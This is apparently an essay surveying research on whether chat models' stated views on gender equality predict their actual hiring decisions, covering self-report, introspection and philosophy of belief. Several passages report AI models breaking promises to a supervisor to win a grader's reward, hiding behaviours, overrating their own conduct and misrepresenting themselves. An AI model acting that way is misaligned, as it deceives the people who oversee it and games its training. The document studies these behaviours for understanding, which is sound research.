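Penalising a model for sexist statements could similarly remove the statements that would have warned an employer without changing the model's choices. The comparison isn't exact, because training still rewarded Google's model for taking shortcuts. Training usually doesn't reward a chat model for preferring men, so there may be less pressure to keep the preference once training discourages talk of it.

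A model may also learn to do whatever it thinks its grader will reward. This is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, because a model that seeks reward then behaves identically to one that follows the developer's intentions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

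The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers taught the grader's preferences through training rather than stating them in the prompt, because a model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised that it was being tested.

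The models were checkpoints saved during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87% and 9% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's belief about what would earn a high score affected its behavior far more late in training.

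These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The size of the effect also varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat following the grader as a tendency in particular situations, not a fixed trait. But across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers, even on matters as trivial as the style of quotation marks. Their responses to disagreements that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little.

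A chat model could reject sexist claims because it has learned that the grader rewards this, which is also why the late checkpoint kept its promise in 91% of cases. The same method could test this for hiring. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward equal treatment, and another on documents in which they reward satisfying the employer. If an employer then hinted that it wanted a man in charge and only the second copy complied, the model's fairness would depend on what it expected to be rewarded for.

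## Can a model report its own dispositions?

A chat model is describing itself when it says "I would rate these two candidates equally", whereas "women lead as well as men" is an opinion about people. A researcher can check the self-description by asking the model to rate the candidates. Reliable self-descriptions would be useful because nobody can test a model on every job and every employer's instructions. Self-ratings on personality questionnaires predict behaviour poorly, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found, but a model's answer about a particular kind of decision is more likely to predict what it does.

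An accurate self-report doesn't prove self-knowledge. A model that predicts it will give in to some users who disagree with it may be right only because most chat models do. Researchers therefore look for privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger, since people know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Evaluators need to find out whether a chat model can report anything about its tendencies that an outsider couldn't work out just as well.

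### Training a tendency without describing it

Betley and colleagues developed the main experimental design in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, without including any statement that the models liked risk. They then asked the models about their attitude to risk in conversations without the examples. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

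*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models. A model that had learned to take risks described itself correctly in 100% of its answers, and one that had learned to write insecure code did so in 82%. A third model had learned a game in which it tried to make someone say a secret word, and about 70% of its answers fitted the word.

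A model that guesses has an even chance of correctly answering some of the questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" But a further test is evidence against guessing. The researchers reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions without fine-tuning, by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations. When they used the vector for risk and asked about code, or the reverse, only 10% to 22% of the answers fitted the tendency they asked about.

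The steering vector also suggests a simple explanation of the whole effect. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning of this kind often works like adding the same vector to every prompt, which pushes the model towards a general concept. A model pushed towards risk would choose the riskier lottery and also say "risk" when asked what it prefers, without examining its choices.

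Such a report is still accurate, because the same change produced both the model's choices and its words, but it stays accurate only while nothing else changes the words. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) followed models through training that made them harmful and then training that reversed it. Their self-descriptions changed with their behaviour both times, though less consistently in models trained on code. Developers directly train what models say about gender, so on that topic a model's self-description could differ from its behaviour.

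### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for more detailed reports. They invented 100 characters with one kind of choice each, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. The options differed on five attributes, including ceiling height and floor area, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score,

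score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where x is an attribute's value and w its weight. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated each model's weights from 50 new choices per character. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without this fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Further training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

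That training also improved reports about new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the preference weights were no longer random and a model could do well by knowing what people usually want from breakfast cereal. The same problem arises when testing a chat model's reports of its tendencies about women managers, because those tendencies come from its ordinary training rather than a random draw.

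### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

An earlier experiment tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict small facts about its own replies, such as the second character or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

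The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with more fine-tuning, without teaching it any new predictions. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulation, working out internally what it would reply and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer replies, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

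Similarity could also explain the advantage, since models predict other models better the more they resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no advantage beyond what this similarity would produce. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves but does not accept that they do it by examining their own processing.

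Accurate predictions from either source would satisfy an employer. The more serious problem is that the model's advantage in predicting itself disappeared on the task closest to testing a disposition, predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time.

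Models can also succeed by using evidence available to anyone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then judged how high its own randomness setting had been. If the prompt had asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally said that the setting was high, whatever it really was. A different model given the same prompt and sentence judged the setting just as well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input words did at least as well, so the models could have predicted the labels without introspecting.

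| How a model could describe itself accurately | Control that excludes it |
|---|---|
| It reads its own earlier choices | Ask for the description in a separate conversation |
| It picks up clues in the prompt | Have an outsider predict from the same prompt |
| It guesses what people usually prefer | Train in random preferences, and question a copy without that training |
| It repeats what text says about AI systems | Train in an unusual tendency, or ask the same question about AI assistants in general |
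| One effect of training shifts both its choices and its words | None of the above; researchers have to look inside the model |

Researchers disagree about whether the last explanation, that a decision and the report of it share computation, is a problem. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own internal states. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) instead treats shared computation as the sign of a trustworthy report.

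### A test of tendencies that models already have

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested self-prediction on a much larger scale, with nine evaluations and 12 model setups. The evaluations covered sycophancy, lying under pressure, demographic bias and other behaviour, and the setups included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning. Each evaluation had several conditions, such as different academic subjects in the sycophancy test. For each condition, the model estimated how often it would show the behaviour in 100 such situations. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the model's measured rates.

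The demographic test used yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs, parole and similar matters. The models had to predict how their approval rate for a given group would differ from their rate for 40-year-old white men.

| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Model on AI assistants in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.15 |
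| Model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Model on AI assistants in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.31 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. This suggests that models have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. The larger models were not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

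The result for demographic bias is especially informative because models differed a lot on that test, so self-knowledge could have improved a model's predictions about itself. Even so, a model's predictions from a description did not help identify its own gaps. Its predictions from the exact questions added a little information beyond other models' behaviour, which may reflect slight self-knowledge or only careful reading. The published scores combine sex with age and race, and cover just seven of the 12 setups because the results from the other five were too noisy to score.

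Models also gave flattering estimates of their own behaviour, with rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI assistants in general. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure in any subject. The demographic test showed no such shift, perhaps because neither direction of the gap is clearly more flattering.

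Blandfort and Pawar suggest why dispositions are harder to report than single replies. When a model works out one reply, that computation contains the answer, and training can teach the model to report it. But a disposition is a rate across hundreds of situations, which no single computation contains. This is consistent with the difference between their results and those of Binder and colleagues, whose models did best on short replies to one prompt.

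Training may still improve the reports. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known quirks, then trained a single add-on that made each copy state its quirk. Qwen3 models named their quirks less than 10% of the time without the add-on, while the 14-billion-parameter version named new quirks 77.3% of the time with it. The method also produced at least one correct description for 50 of 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour.

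The add-on worked less well on behaviour that the starting model already had. Correct reports fell from 22% to 8% in one such case and from 26% to 10% in another. A gender bias from ordinary training would be such behaviour. The add-on can also invent behaviours. In 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden behaviours, it wrongly claimed that the model was underperforming on purpose.

Results are also mixed when models explain particular decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model did. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained to explain themselves gave confident, specific accounts that were often wrong, and strong predictors did worse after reading them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged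 access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Predicting a gap between male and female candidates

A researcher could apply the same method to hiring for a management post. The model would read a description of the post and estimate, for 100 matched pairs of résumés, how often it would interview only the woman and how often only the man. The researcher would then submit the résumés and compare the results with the estimates. No published study appears to have done this, though the demographic test by Blandfort and Pawar comes closest. The model's written reasoning would be a poor substitute for this test, since it can omit a factor that changed the decision. Models also differ in how often they mention demographic factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Grok 4.1 Fast did so far more often than other models.

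Real gaps are often so small that a model could pass this test without any information about its own dispositions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured the gap in résumé screening for 13 models. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, and the other 12 models were within about two points of zero, so a promise of equal treatment would have been nearly correct for those 12. But a small net gap can include many unequal decisions. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, so 2,577 decisions depended on sex, although the net gap was only 1.92 points.

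This example, with invented numbers, shows why the method of scoring the predictions matters. Suppose a model reviews 100 matched pairs of applicants for a post as operations director. It selects only the woman for interview in 10 pairs, selects only the man in 6, and treats both alike in 84, a gap of 4 percentage points in favour of women. The table compares three invented sets of predictions.

| Invented predictions | Predicted gap | Error in the gap | Pairs predicted correctly |
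|---|---|---|---|
| Right totals, mostly wrong pairs | 4 points | 0 | 72 |
| "No difference" every time | 0 points | 4 points | 84 |
| Finds 8 of the 10 pairs that favour the woman, none that favour the man | 8 points | 4 points | 92 |

The predictions with the right totals match the average gap exactly, but they are useless for individual candidates, since scattering the same totals over the pairs at random would also get about 72 right. Always predicting "no difference" gets more pairs right, but only because most pairs show no difference. The predictions that find eight real cases put the gap at twice its actual size, yet they are the only ones that would help an employer decide which applications need a second look.

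*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) found a similar conflict in real models. The researchers gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about promotions, loans and other matters to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B, varying the person's race and sex. The models had to estimate what they would have decided if they had not known either. The researchers then removed those details and recorded the models' actual decisions.

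The estimates partly reduced the average bias between groups, although Qwen continued to favour women. In individual cases, however, the estimates were further on average from the truly blind answers than the models' ordinary answers were. The average distance, measured in log-odds of "yes", rose from 1.34 to 5.46 for Qwen and from 3.85 to 9.24 for GPT-4.1. Some of that increase may be harmless, since a model's log-odds of "yes" can rise sharply without changing its decision. But in a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 switched from favouring men to favouring women when it tried to answer as if it did not know the applicant's sex.

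Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. When GPT-4.1 was asked to estimate its blind decision, it used the tool 35% of the time. Its prompts never stated the person's race or sex, though they sometimes left in a "he" or "she". A model that answers this way has run a behavioural check on itself, and a researcher could run the same check without asking for a self-report.

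## Can an answer that training produced be evidence of a value?

Developers train chat models to reject the claim that men make better managers than women. A model with that training would probably reject the claim however it treated men and women elsewhere, which is a reason to discount its answer. This sceptical argument has two premises. The first is that an answer is evidence of a value only if a model that has the value is more likely to give it than a model that lacks the value. The second is that fine-tuning makes both kinds of model almost certain to give the egalitarian answer. If both premises are true, the answer shows almost nothing about whether the model has the value.

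A model might learn in training to say that it values equal treatment without having that value. If it did have the value, it would also apply it beyond the questions it was trained on, for example when shortlisting candidates or dividing up work.

### The argument in numbers

The standard measure of how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another is the likelihood ratio. Here it is

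ratio = P(answer | value) / P(answer | no value).

Multiplying the odds that the model has the value by this ratio gives the odds after hearing the answer, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that a model with the value rejects the claim about men 98% of the time, and a model without it does so 95% of the time. These figures are invented, but they fit a question that was heavily drilled in training. A rejection is then about 1.03 times as likely (0.98/0.95) from a model with the value as from one without it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had the value would raise that to 50.8% after seeing a rejection.

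Now suppose that a user asks the model to plan the reopening of a flooded factory and to put one of two engineers, a woman and a man, in charge. The woman has a slightly better record, and the prompt doesn't mention gender or fairness. A model with the value might choose her 70% of the time, because other details matter too. A model that lacks the value and leans towards men might choose her 35% of the time. If the model chooses her, the ratio is 2, and the same person would go from 50% to about 67% confidence that it has the value.

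| Observation | Probability with the value | Probability without it | Ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the claim about men | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 50.8% |
| Accepts the claim about men | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 28.6% |
| Puts the woman in charge | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.00 | 66.7% |
| Puts the man in charge | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 31.6% |

Asking a weak question many times does little to strengthen the evidence, because the answers are not independent. If 100 rejections were independent, their combined ratio would be about 22, and the estimate would rise from 50% to 96%. But a model that has learned only the reply will give it nearly every time, so the 99 answers after the first add very little. The same is true of 100 factory prompts that differ only in the engineers' names.

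The factory example also leaves out a third kind of model, one that favours women. It might choose the woman 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a fair model, so her selection would be slightly better evidence of favouritism towards women than of equal treatment. A second prompt in which the man has the better record would help. If the probabilities mirror those in the first, a fair model chooses the stronger candidate both times with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. For a model that favours either sex, the probability is 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32. The ratio is only about 1.6, so the test would still need many varied pairs of prompts.

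### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is sound, but the likelihood ratio depends on the alternative hypothesis. If a model that openly considered men superior would reject the claim only 5% of the time, the rejection favours the egalitarian hypothesis over open sexism by about 20 to 1. This is strong evidence, but few people who know how developers train chat models expected open sexism.

The premise also concerns only how much an answer should change an estimate of whether a model has the value. Suppose someone has good reason to think that 80% of models with a certain kind of training acquire the value. After hearing the drilled answer from one of these models, they should be about 80.5% confident that it has the value. Nearly all of that confidence comes from what they know about the training, but it may still be justified. The argument therefore doesn't support a sceptic's conclusion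 that the model probably lacks the value.

The second premise is very plausible for the claim that men manage better, which GPT-5.2 strongly rejected every time in the mirrored-items test. It is less plausible for everything else a model might say about women at work. For example, a model is less likely to have trained on a user asking whether their deputy, a woman who cried in two meetings, should lead a merger. Decisions can also be heavily trained, since a developer could use thousands of résumé pairs with the names swapped, which are now a familiar test. The sceptical argument therefore applies to responses a model has been heavily trained to give, whether they are opinions or choices.

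Nobody knows whether 0.95 is the right figure for the drilled question. To estimate it, researchers would need models that had learned the reply but lacked the value. They could try to make one by fine-tuning a copy of a model to reject sexist statements but still favour men in hiring, then compare it with a copy fine-tuned to reject the statements and hire fairly. The questions that the two copies answered differently would be the informative ones. However, an artificial bias might be more obvious than one a model picked up from ordinary text.

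### Values acquired through reward

One reply to the sceptic is that rewarding good answers may give a model the value, as developers hope it will. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes fine-tuning meant to build traits and values into a model's weights so that they persist in every conversation. This fine-tuning uses ordinary training methods with a narrower aim, and was largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. The reply doesn't change the likelihood ratio, because a model that had failed to acquire the value would still give the answer. It does give a reason to start with a higher estimate of the probability that the model has the value. How much higher depends on the evidence that such training affects behaviour beyond the answers it rewards.

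Marks and colleagues report that a trained preference spread to an unfamiliar setting. They wrote a user's message proposing that a coin flip decide which of two tasks the model would do. On heads it would calculate a probability with dice, and on tails it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it consistently gave more probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each result about 50%.

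Fine-tuning mostly trains a model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, but here the model was writing the user's side and predicting a coin flip. So the preference had spread beyond the format in which the model learned it. But one task in each pair was among the model's least preferred, and the published example is an extremely harmful request, which developers train against about as hard as they train against anything. A mild preference for fair shortlists might not spread as far. Researchers could easily test this by having heads lead to a blind review of applications and tails to a manager picking people he already knows.

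A second reply is that people's values are instilled too. Someone whose parents taught them that women and men are equals may hold that view as firmly as someone who worked it out alone, and we would not call the view fake just because it came from their parents. Schwitzgebel defends a general version of this point, on which having a belief means having the right pattern of dispositions, however the believer acquired them.

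The origin of an answer can still matter as evidence, because it indicates which questions the model has rehearsed. Similarly, an interviewer who asks applicants whether they support equal opportunities will hear "yes" from nearly all of them, including those who go on to promote only men. The likelihood ratio for that answer is therefore also close to 1, and it does little to separate the two groups. The interviewer needs to know how applicants behave in situations they did not prepare for, and that is the right test for a model as well.

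The sceptic's second premise would not apply to preferences that developers had no reason to train. Wang and colleagues argue that models have some preferences of this kind. They let 20 models write freely, then turned some of the results into "leisure" questions that would prompt similar writing. When models had to choose between answering these and answering real questions from Quora, nearly all preferred the leisure questions to every other type. Most of the free writing was contemplative, on themes such as memory and attention, which have little obvious connection with what developers reward.

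This is suggestive, but writing quality offers a partial explanation, because the models also preferred well-written questions, and the leisure questions came from a language model while the others came from the public. The researchers also had no base models for comparison, so they could not test which preferences came from the pretraining text and which from fine-tuning. Their approach is still useful for studying gender, because a choice that no developer thought to reward or punish would be far more informative than a reply to a famous sexist claim.

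### Two objections to the comparison with people

We trust people's values partly because we see them act on those values even when they lose something by it. A manager who promotes the better-qualified woman, and loses a friend who wanted the job, gives much stronger evidence of their values than one who signs a diversity statement. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* applies this standard to models. People show that they value something by acting to get it, and that they value it more than something else by working harder for it. A model that only picks between two described outcomes has no chance to do either. Zhou and Ackerman gave models that chance in a writing competition, but the models wrote no better when an outcome they preferred was at stake.

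It is hard to say what would count as a sacrifice for a model. Doing tedious work might, since the models in the study by Wang and colleagues tended to avoid it. A researcher could give a model 80 job applications and let it either read them all or rank the applicants by years of unbroken employment, which would be quicker but would disadvantage many mothers. Reading them all would look more like a sacrifice than agreeing that mothers deserve a fair chance. But a model might do so only because it had learned to be thorough, so the researcher would also need to test it on a version in which the quick rule was harmless.

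Another candidate is expected reward. In experiments on OpenAI's o3, a late checkpoint that believed its grader rewarded finishing the task kept its promise to a supervisor only 13% of the time. That model had received no safety training, but the result shows how a model could fail to act on what it has said when doing so would lower its expected reward.

The other objection is that a network can learn a reply without learning anything more general. Marks and colleagues explain one way this could happen, using a network that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be honest, and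 it would be no evidence of what Alice would say on any other subject.

A network could handle gender the same way, by switching to a careful personnel officer when someone asks about women managers and to an ordinary office worker when someone wants a workshop planned. The officer's answers would be consistent, well reasoned and even sincere, but they would not predict how the office worker allocated the jobs. This is only a possibility, and Marks and colleagues offer the Olympics example as a thought experiment. But it shows why a convincing explanation of an egalitarian answer is not enough evidence of a value, since the same mechanism could produce the explanation.

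### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Philosophers' accounts of what it takes to have an attitude lead to different conclusions when a model's responses conflict. GPT-4o is a good test case. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, it agreed with only 14% of stereotyped statements about careers and families, but followed the stereotype in 81% of its word pairings. In the Japanese résumé study, it scored the same résumés slightly higher when they had women's names.

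Dispositional accounts identify a belief with a broad pattern of actions and reactions. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than it should, and this affects her grading. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that she believes in racial equality or that she doesn't. She is like a computer that is stable except after a print job. A careful owner would describe when it crashes rather than call it stable or unstable.

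A simple answer is enough for some purposes. Someone predicting which side Juliet will take in a debate can say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising another about whether to take Juliet's class can reasonably say that Juliet does not.

Other philosophers have looked for a more definite verdict. As Schwitzgebel describes their views, Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler think Juliet's considered judgement shows what she believes, because belief belongs to the part of the mind that responds to evidence. Gendler calls the remaining automatic responses "alief". David Hunter thinks her everyday conduct shows what she believes, and Darrell Rowbottom suggests that her degree of belief changes with the context. Schwitzgebel replies to Gendler that habits often respond to evidence too, and that people often hold considered opinions regardless of it. He thinks many liberals, for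 example, would be slow to give up their belief in racial equality if good evidence against it appeared.

His reply applies well to chat models, whose firmest answers may depend little on evidence. GPT-5.2 firmly rejected the claim about male managers. It was almost as certain that job candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, though there seems to be no good research on that question. Gendler's distinction would favour GPT-4o's answer over its pairings only if the answer was more responsive to evidence, and nobody has tested whether it was.

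Rowbottom's view fits a chat model better than it fits a person. Schwitzgebel objects that, on this view, we cannot say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. This objection is less pressing for a model, which isn't doing anything between prompts. But an employer choosing a model still has to predict what it will do in many contexts, and "it depends on the context" doesn't help much unless someone specifies which contexts matter.

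GPT-4o also differs from Juliet in that its conduct is inconsistent. Her conduct leans in one direction, so an observer could plausibly say that she really believes in white superiority. GPT-4o's word pairings follow the stereotype about women, but its résumé scores favour them. Even a philosopher who trusted conduct over words would have trouble naming the belief that its conduct reveals.

On Schwitzgebel's account, some deviations count more than others. A man who trembles on a high glass floor can still believe it will hold him, because his deviation is narrow and has an obvious excuse. The word pairings may be excusable too, since GPT-4o had to fill both blanks and could not answer that neither word fitted. Schwitzgebel similarly thinks a biased score on the Implicit Association Test might not justify calling someone a racist, though it casts doubt on the depth of their egalitarianism.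 The résumé scores are harder to excuse, because GPT-4o could easily have given both versions the same number.

For language models, Schwitzgebel proposes a less demanding notion, "belief*", which leaves out consciousness. Roughly, a model believes* a claim if it consistently affirms the claim when asked, uses it when it bears on other subjects, rarely contradicts it, draws the obvious conclusions from it, and keeps to it unless new evidence appears. GPT-4o does well at affirming that men and women are equally capable, but less well at drawing the obvious conclusions, such as that a different name makes no difference between otherwise identical résumés.

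But the difference in scores was small, and Schwitzgebel requires only that an ascription be good enough for its purpose. It would be reasonable to say that GPT-4o believes* in equality when predicting what it will write in an essay on women in management, but risky when two candidates are almost tied. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, he applies a similar test to himself, asking whether he is as ready to see academic brilliance in a woman as in a man. If he isn't, then on his view he doesn't fully believe what he says about equality.

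The opposing view, intellectualism, is that people whose words and conduct conflict believe what they say. Marley-Payne rejects this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, and traces much of its appeal to the idea that beliefs are intelligent states and that only language and conscious thought are sophisticated enough to involve them. The view would be hard to apply to GPT-4o anyway, because the model's opinions, word pairings and résumé scores are all text. An intellectualist would need some other reason to treat "women lead as well as men" as speech and "8 out of 10" as conduct.

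### Attitudes as the best explanation

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, summarise interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. This is true of people but not of apples. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models provide some evidence of meeting this condition when they use names to refer to new things, because attributing beliefs and intentions to them is an easier way to explain this than describing the network's internal workings.

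In practice this account has much in common with the dispositional one. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that both depend on how an agent tends to act. Its main example is a simulated character run on a language model. The character is described as having the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it acts in ways that make sense for someone who wants one. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat dispositions to act as a requirement separate from internal representations. A model could represent the difference between a fair and an unfair shortlist very well and still have no steady tendency to produce the fair one.

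An interpretationist would look for the beliefs and desires that make the most sense of GPT-4o's three results. Perhaps it believes that men and women are equal, wants to treat them fairly, and took the word test to be about common stereotypes. That would explain the answers and the pairings but not the higher scores for women. Or perhaps it wants to avoid looking sexist. That would explain the answers and the scores, but it would explain the pairings only if GPT-4o didn't notice that they might look sexist.

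The two interpretations make different predictions. If GPT-4o wanted to avoid looking sexist, its preference for women should shrink when the employer says that nobody will compare scores by sex. If it wanted only to be fair, that remark should make no difference. Researchers would have to write down such predictions in advance, because they could make almost any behaviour look rational by adding desires afterwards. They should also compare both interpretations with a simple rule such as "add a little to women's scores". The rule would predict the résumé results just as well, so attributing beliefs and desires to GPT-4o is worthwhile only if it also helps predict behaviour in other tasks.

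### Whose attitude is it?

Another approach attributes the attitudes to a character the model is playing. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays the game chooses an object at the start and keeps it in mind. A chat model may play the part of such a person without having chosen anything. If the user gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the model can name a different object each time, and each may fit its earlier replies.

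According to *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the network starts with no commitment to particular beliefs and uses the text so far to narrow down the writer's likely beliefs and desires. To continue a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, for example, it has to predict what else someone who thinks they are sentient would believe.

On the role-play view, GPT-4o's results may not conflict, because the model could be playing a different character well in each test. It may answer a direct question as a helpful assistant with modern opinions, respond to a list of words as someone solving a puzzle would, and review résumés as a recruiter. Stated attitudes can still be useful on this view, but the assistant's opinions predict the recruiter's decisions only if the two characters are similar, which has to be tested.

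Marks and colleagues think that they are usually the same character. In their persona selection model, the network learns to simulate many characters from text, and fine-tuning selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A strict version of this idea treats each training reply as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given the reply become more likely, and others become less likely, as in Bayes' rule:

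P(character | reply) ∝ P(reply | character) × P(character).

If this is right, the sceptic's ratio also applies to the training itself. Suppose that before training on gender, the network gives a 30% probability to a sincere egalitarian, 50% to a cautious employee who knows what not to say, and 20% to an open sexist. The egalitarian would reject the claim about male managers with probability 0.98, the cautious employee with 0.95, and the sexist with 0.05. After one such rejection, the probabilities are about 38%, 61% and 1%. The reply nearly rules out the sexist, but the cautious employee is still well ahead of the egalitarian because the two were almost equally likely to give it.

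A training example with a ratio of 2, such as a fair choice in the factory case, would raise the sincere egalitarian much more, from 38% to about 55%. So the questions that reveal least to an evaluator may also have the least effect on the character the network learns. This would help explain why training on examples that closely resembled the blackmail tests changed Claude models so little. The calculation is only a sketch, and Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong, partly because fine-tuned models contain some internal features that their base models lack.

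The evidence is better for the looser claim that a training example's meaning depends on what it implies about the character. Training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general, but Marks and colleagues report that this did not happen when the user's messages explicitly asked for such code. Writing it was then a sign of obedience rather than malice. What an egalitarian answer implies could also depend on the prompt. If the training prompt says "follow company policy on discrimination", the answer suggests an employee who follows policy, but if a user asks for a frank opinion and seems to hope for a sexist one, the same answer suggests someone who means it.

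Marks and colleagues also warn against training models to deny things about themselves. A model that learns to say it has no emotions might come to portray a character who has them and lies about it. By the same reasoning, training a model to say "I have no gender bias" may be risky if it can detect such bias in its own work. It would be safer to train it to say "I try to judge people on their record, but I may not always succeed", because an honest character could say that.

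On this view, GPT-4o's results look ordinary. Plenty of recruiters believe in equality, know the stereotypes well and give women the benefit of the doubt. But this success is less impressive than it seems, because almost any combination of results would fit some kind of person. The persona selection model would be more useful if it could predict, before the résumé test, whether the Assistant would favour women, men or neither. Its proponents also leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. The network might have aims of its own, or a simple mechanism might switch between characters, as in the Olympics example.

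### Perhaps there is no attitude to report

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, GPT-4o's sentence about women managers does not mean that women manage well and cannot report a belief. A critic who accepts this view therefore cannot also accuse the model of saying one thing and believing another.

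A softer version allows that the outputs are useful. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) compares learning from a chatbot to learning from fiction. A reader can learn facts about whaling from a novel whose narrator never existed, and a manager could likewise learn something true about leadership research from a model that asserts nothing.

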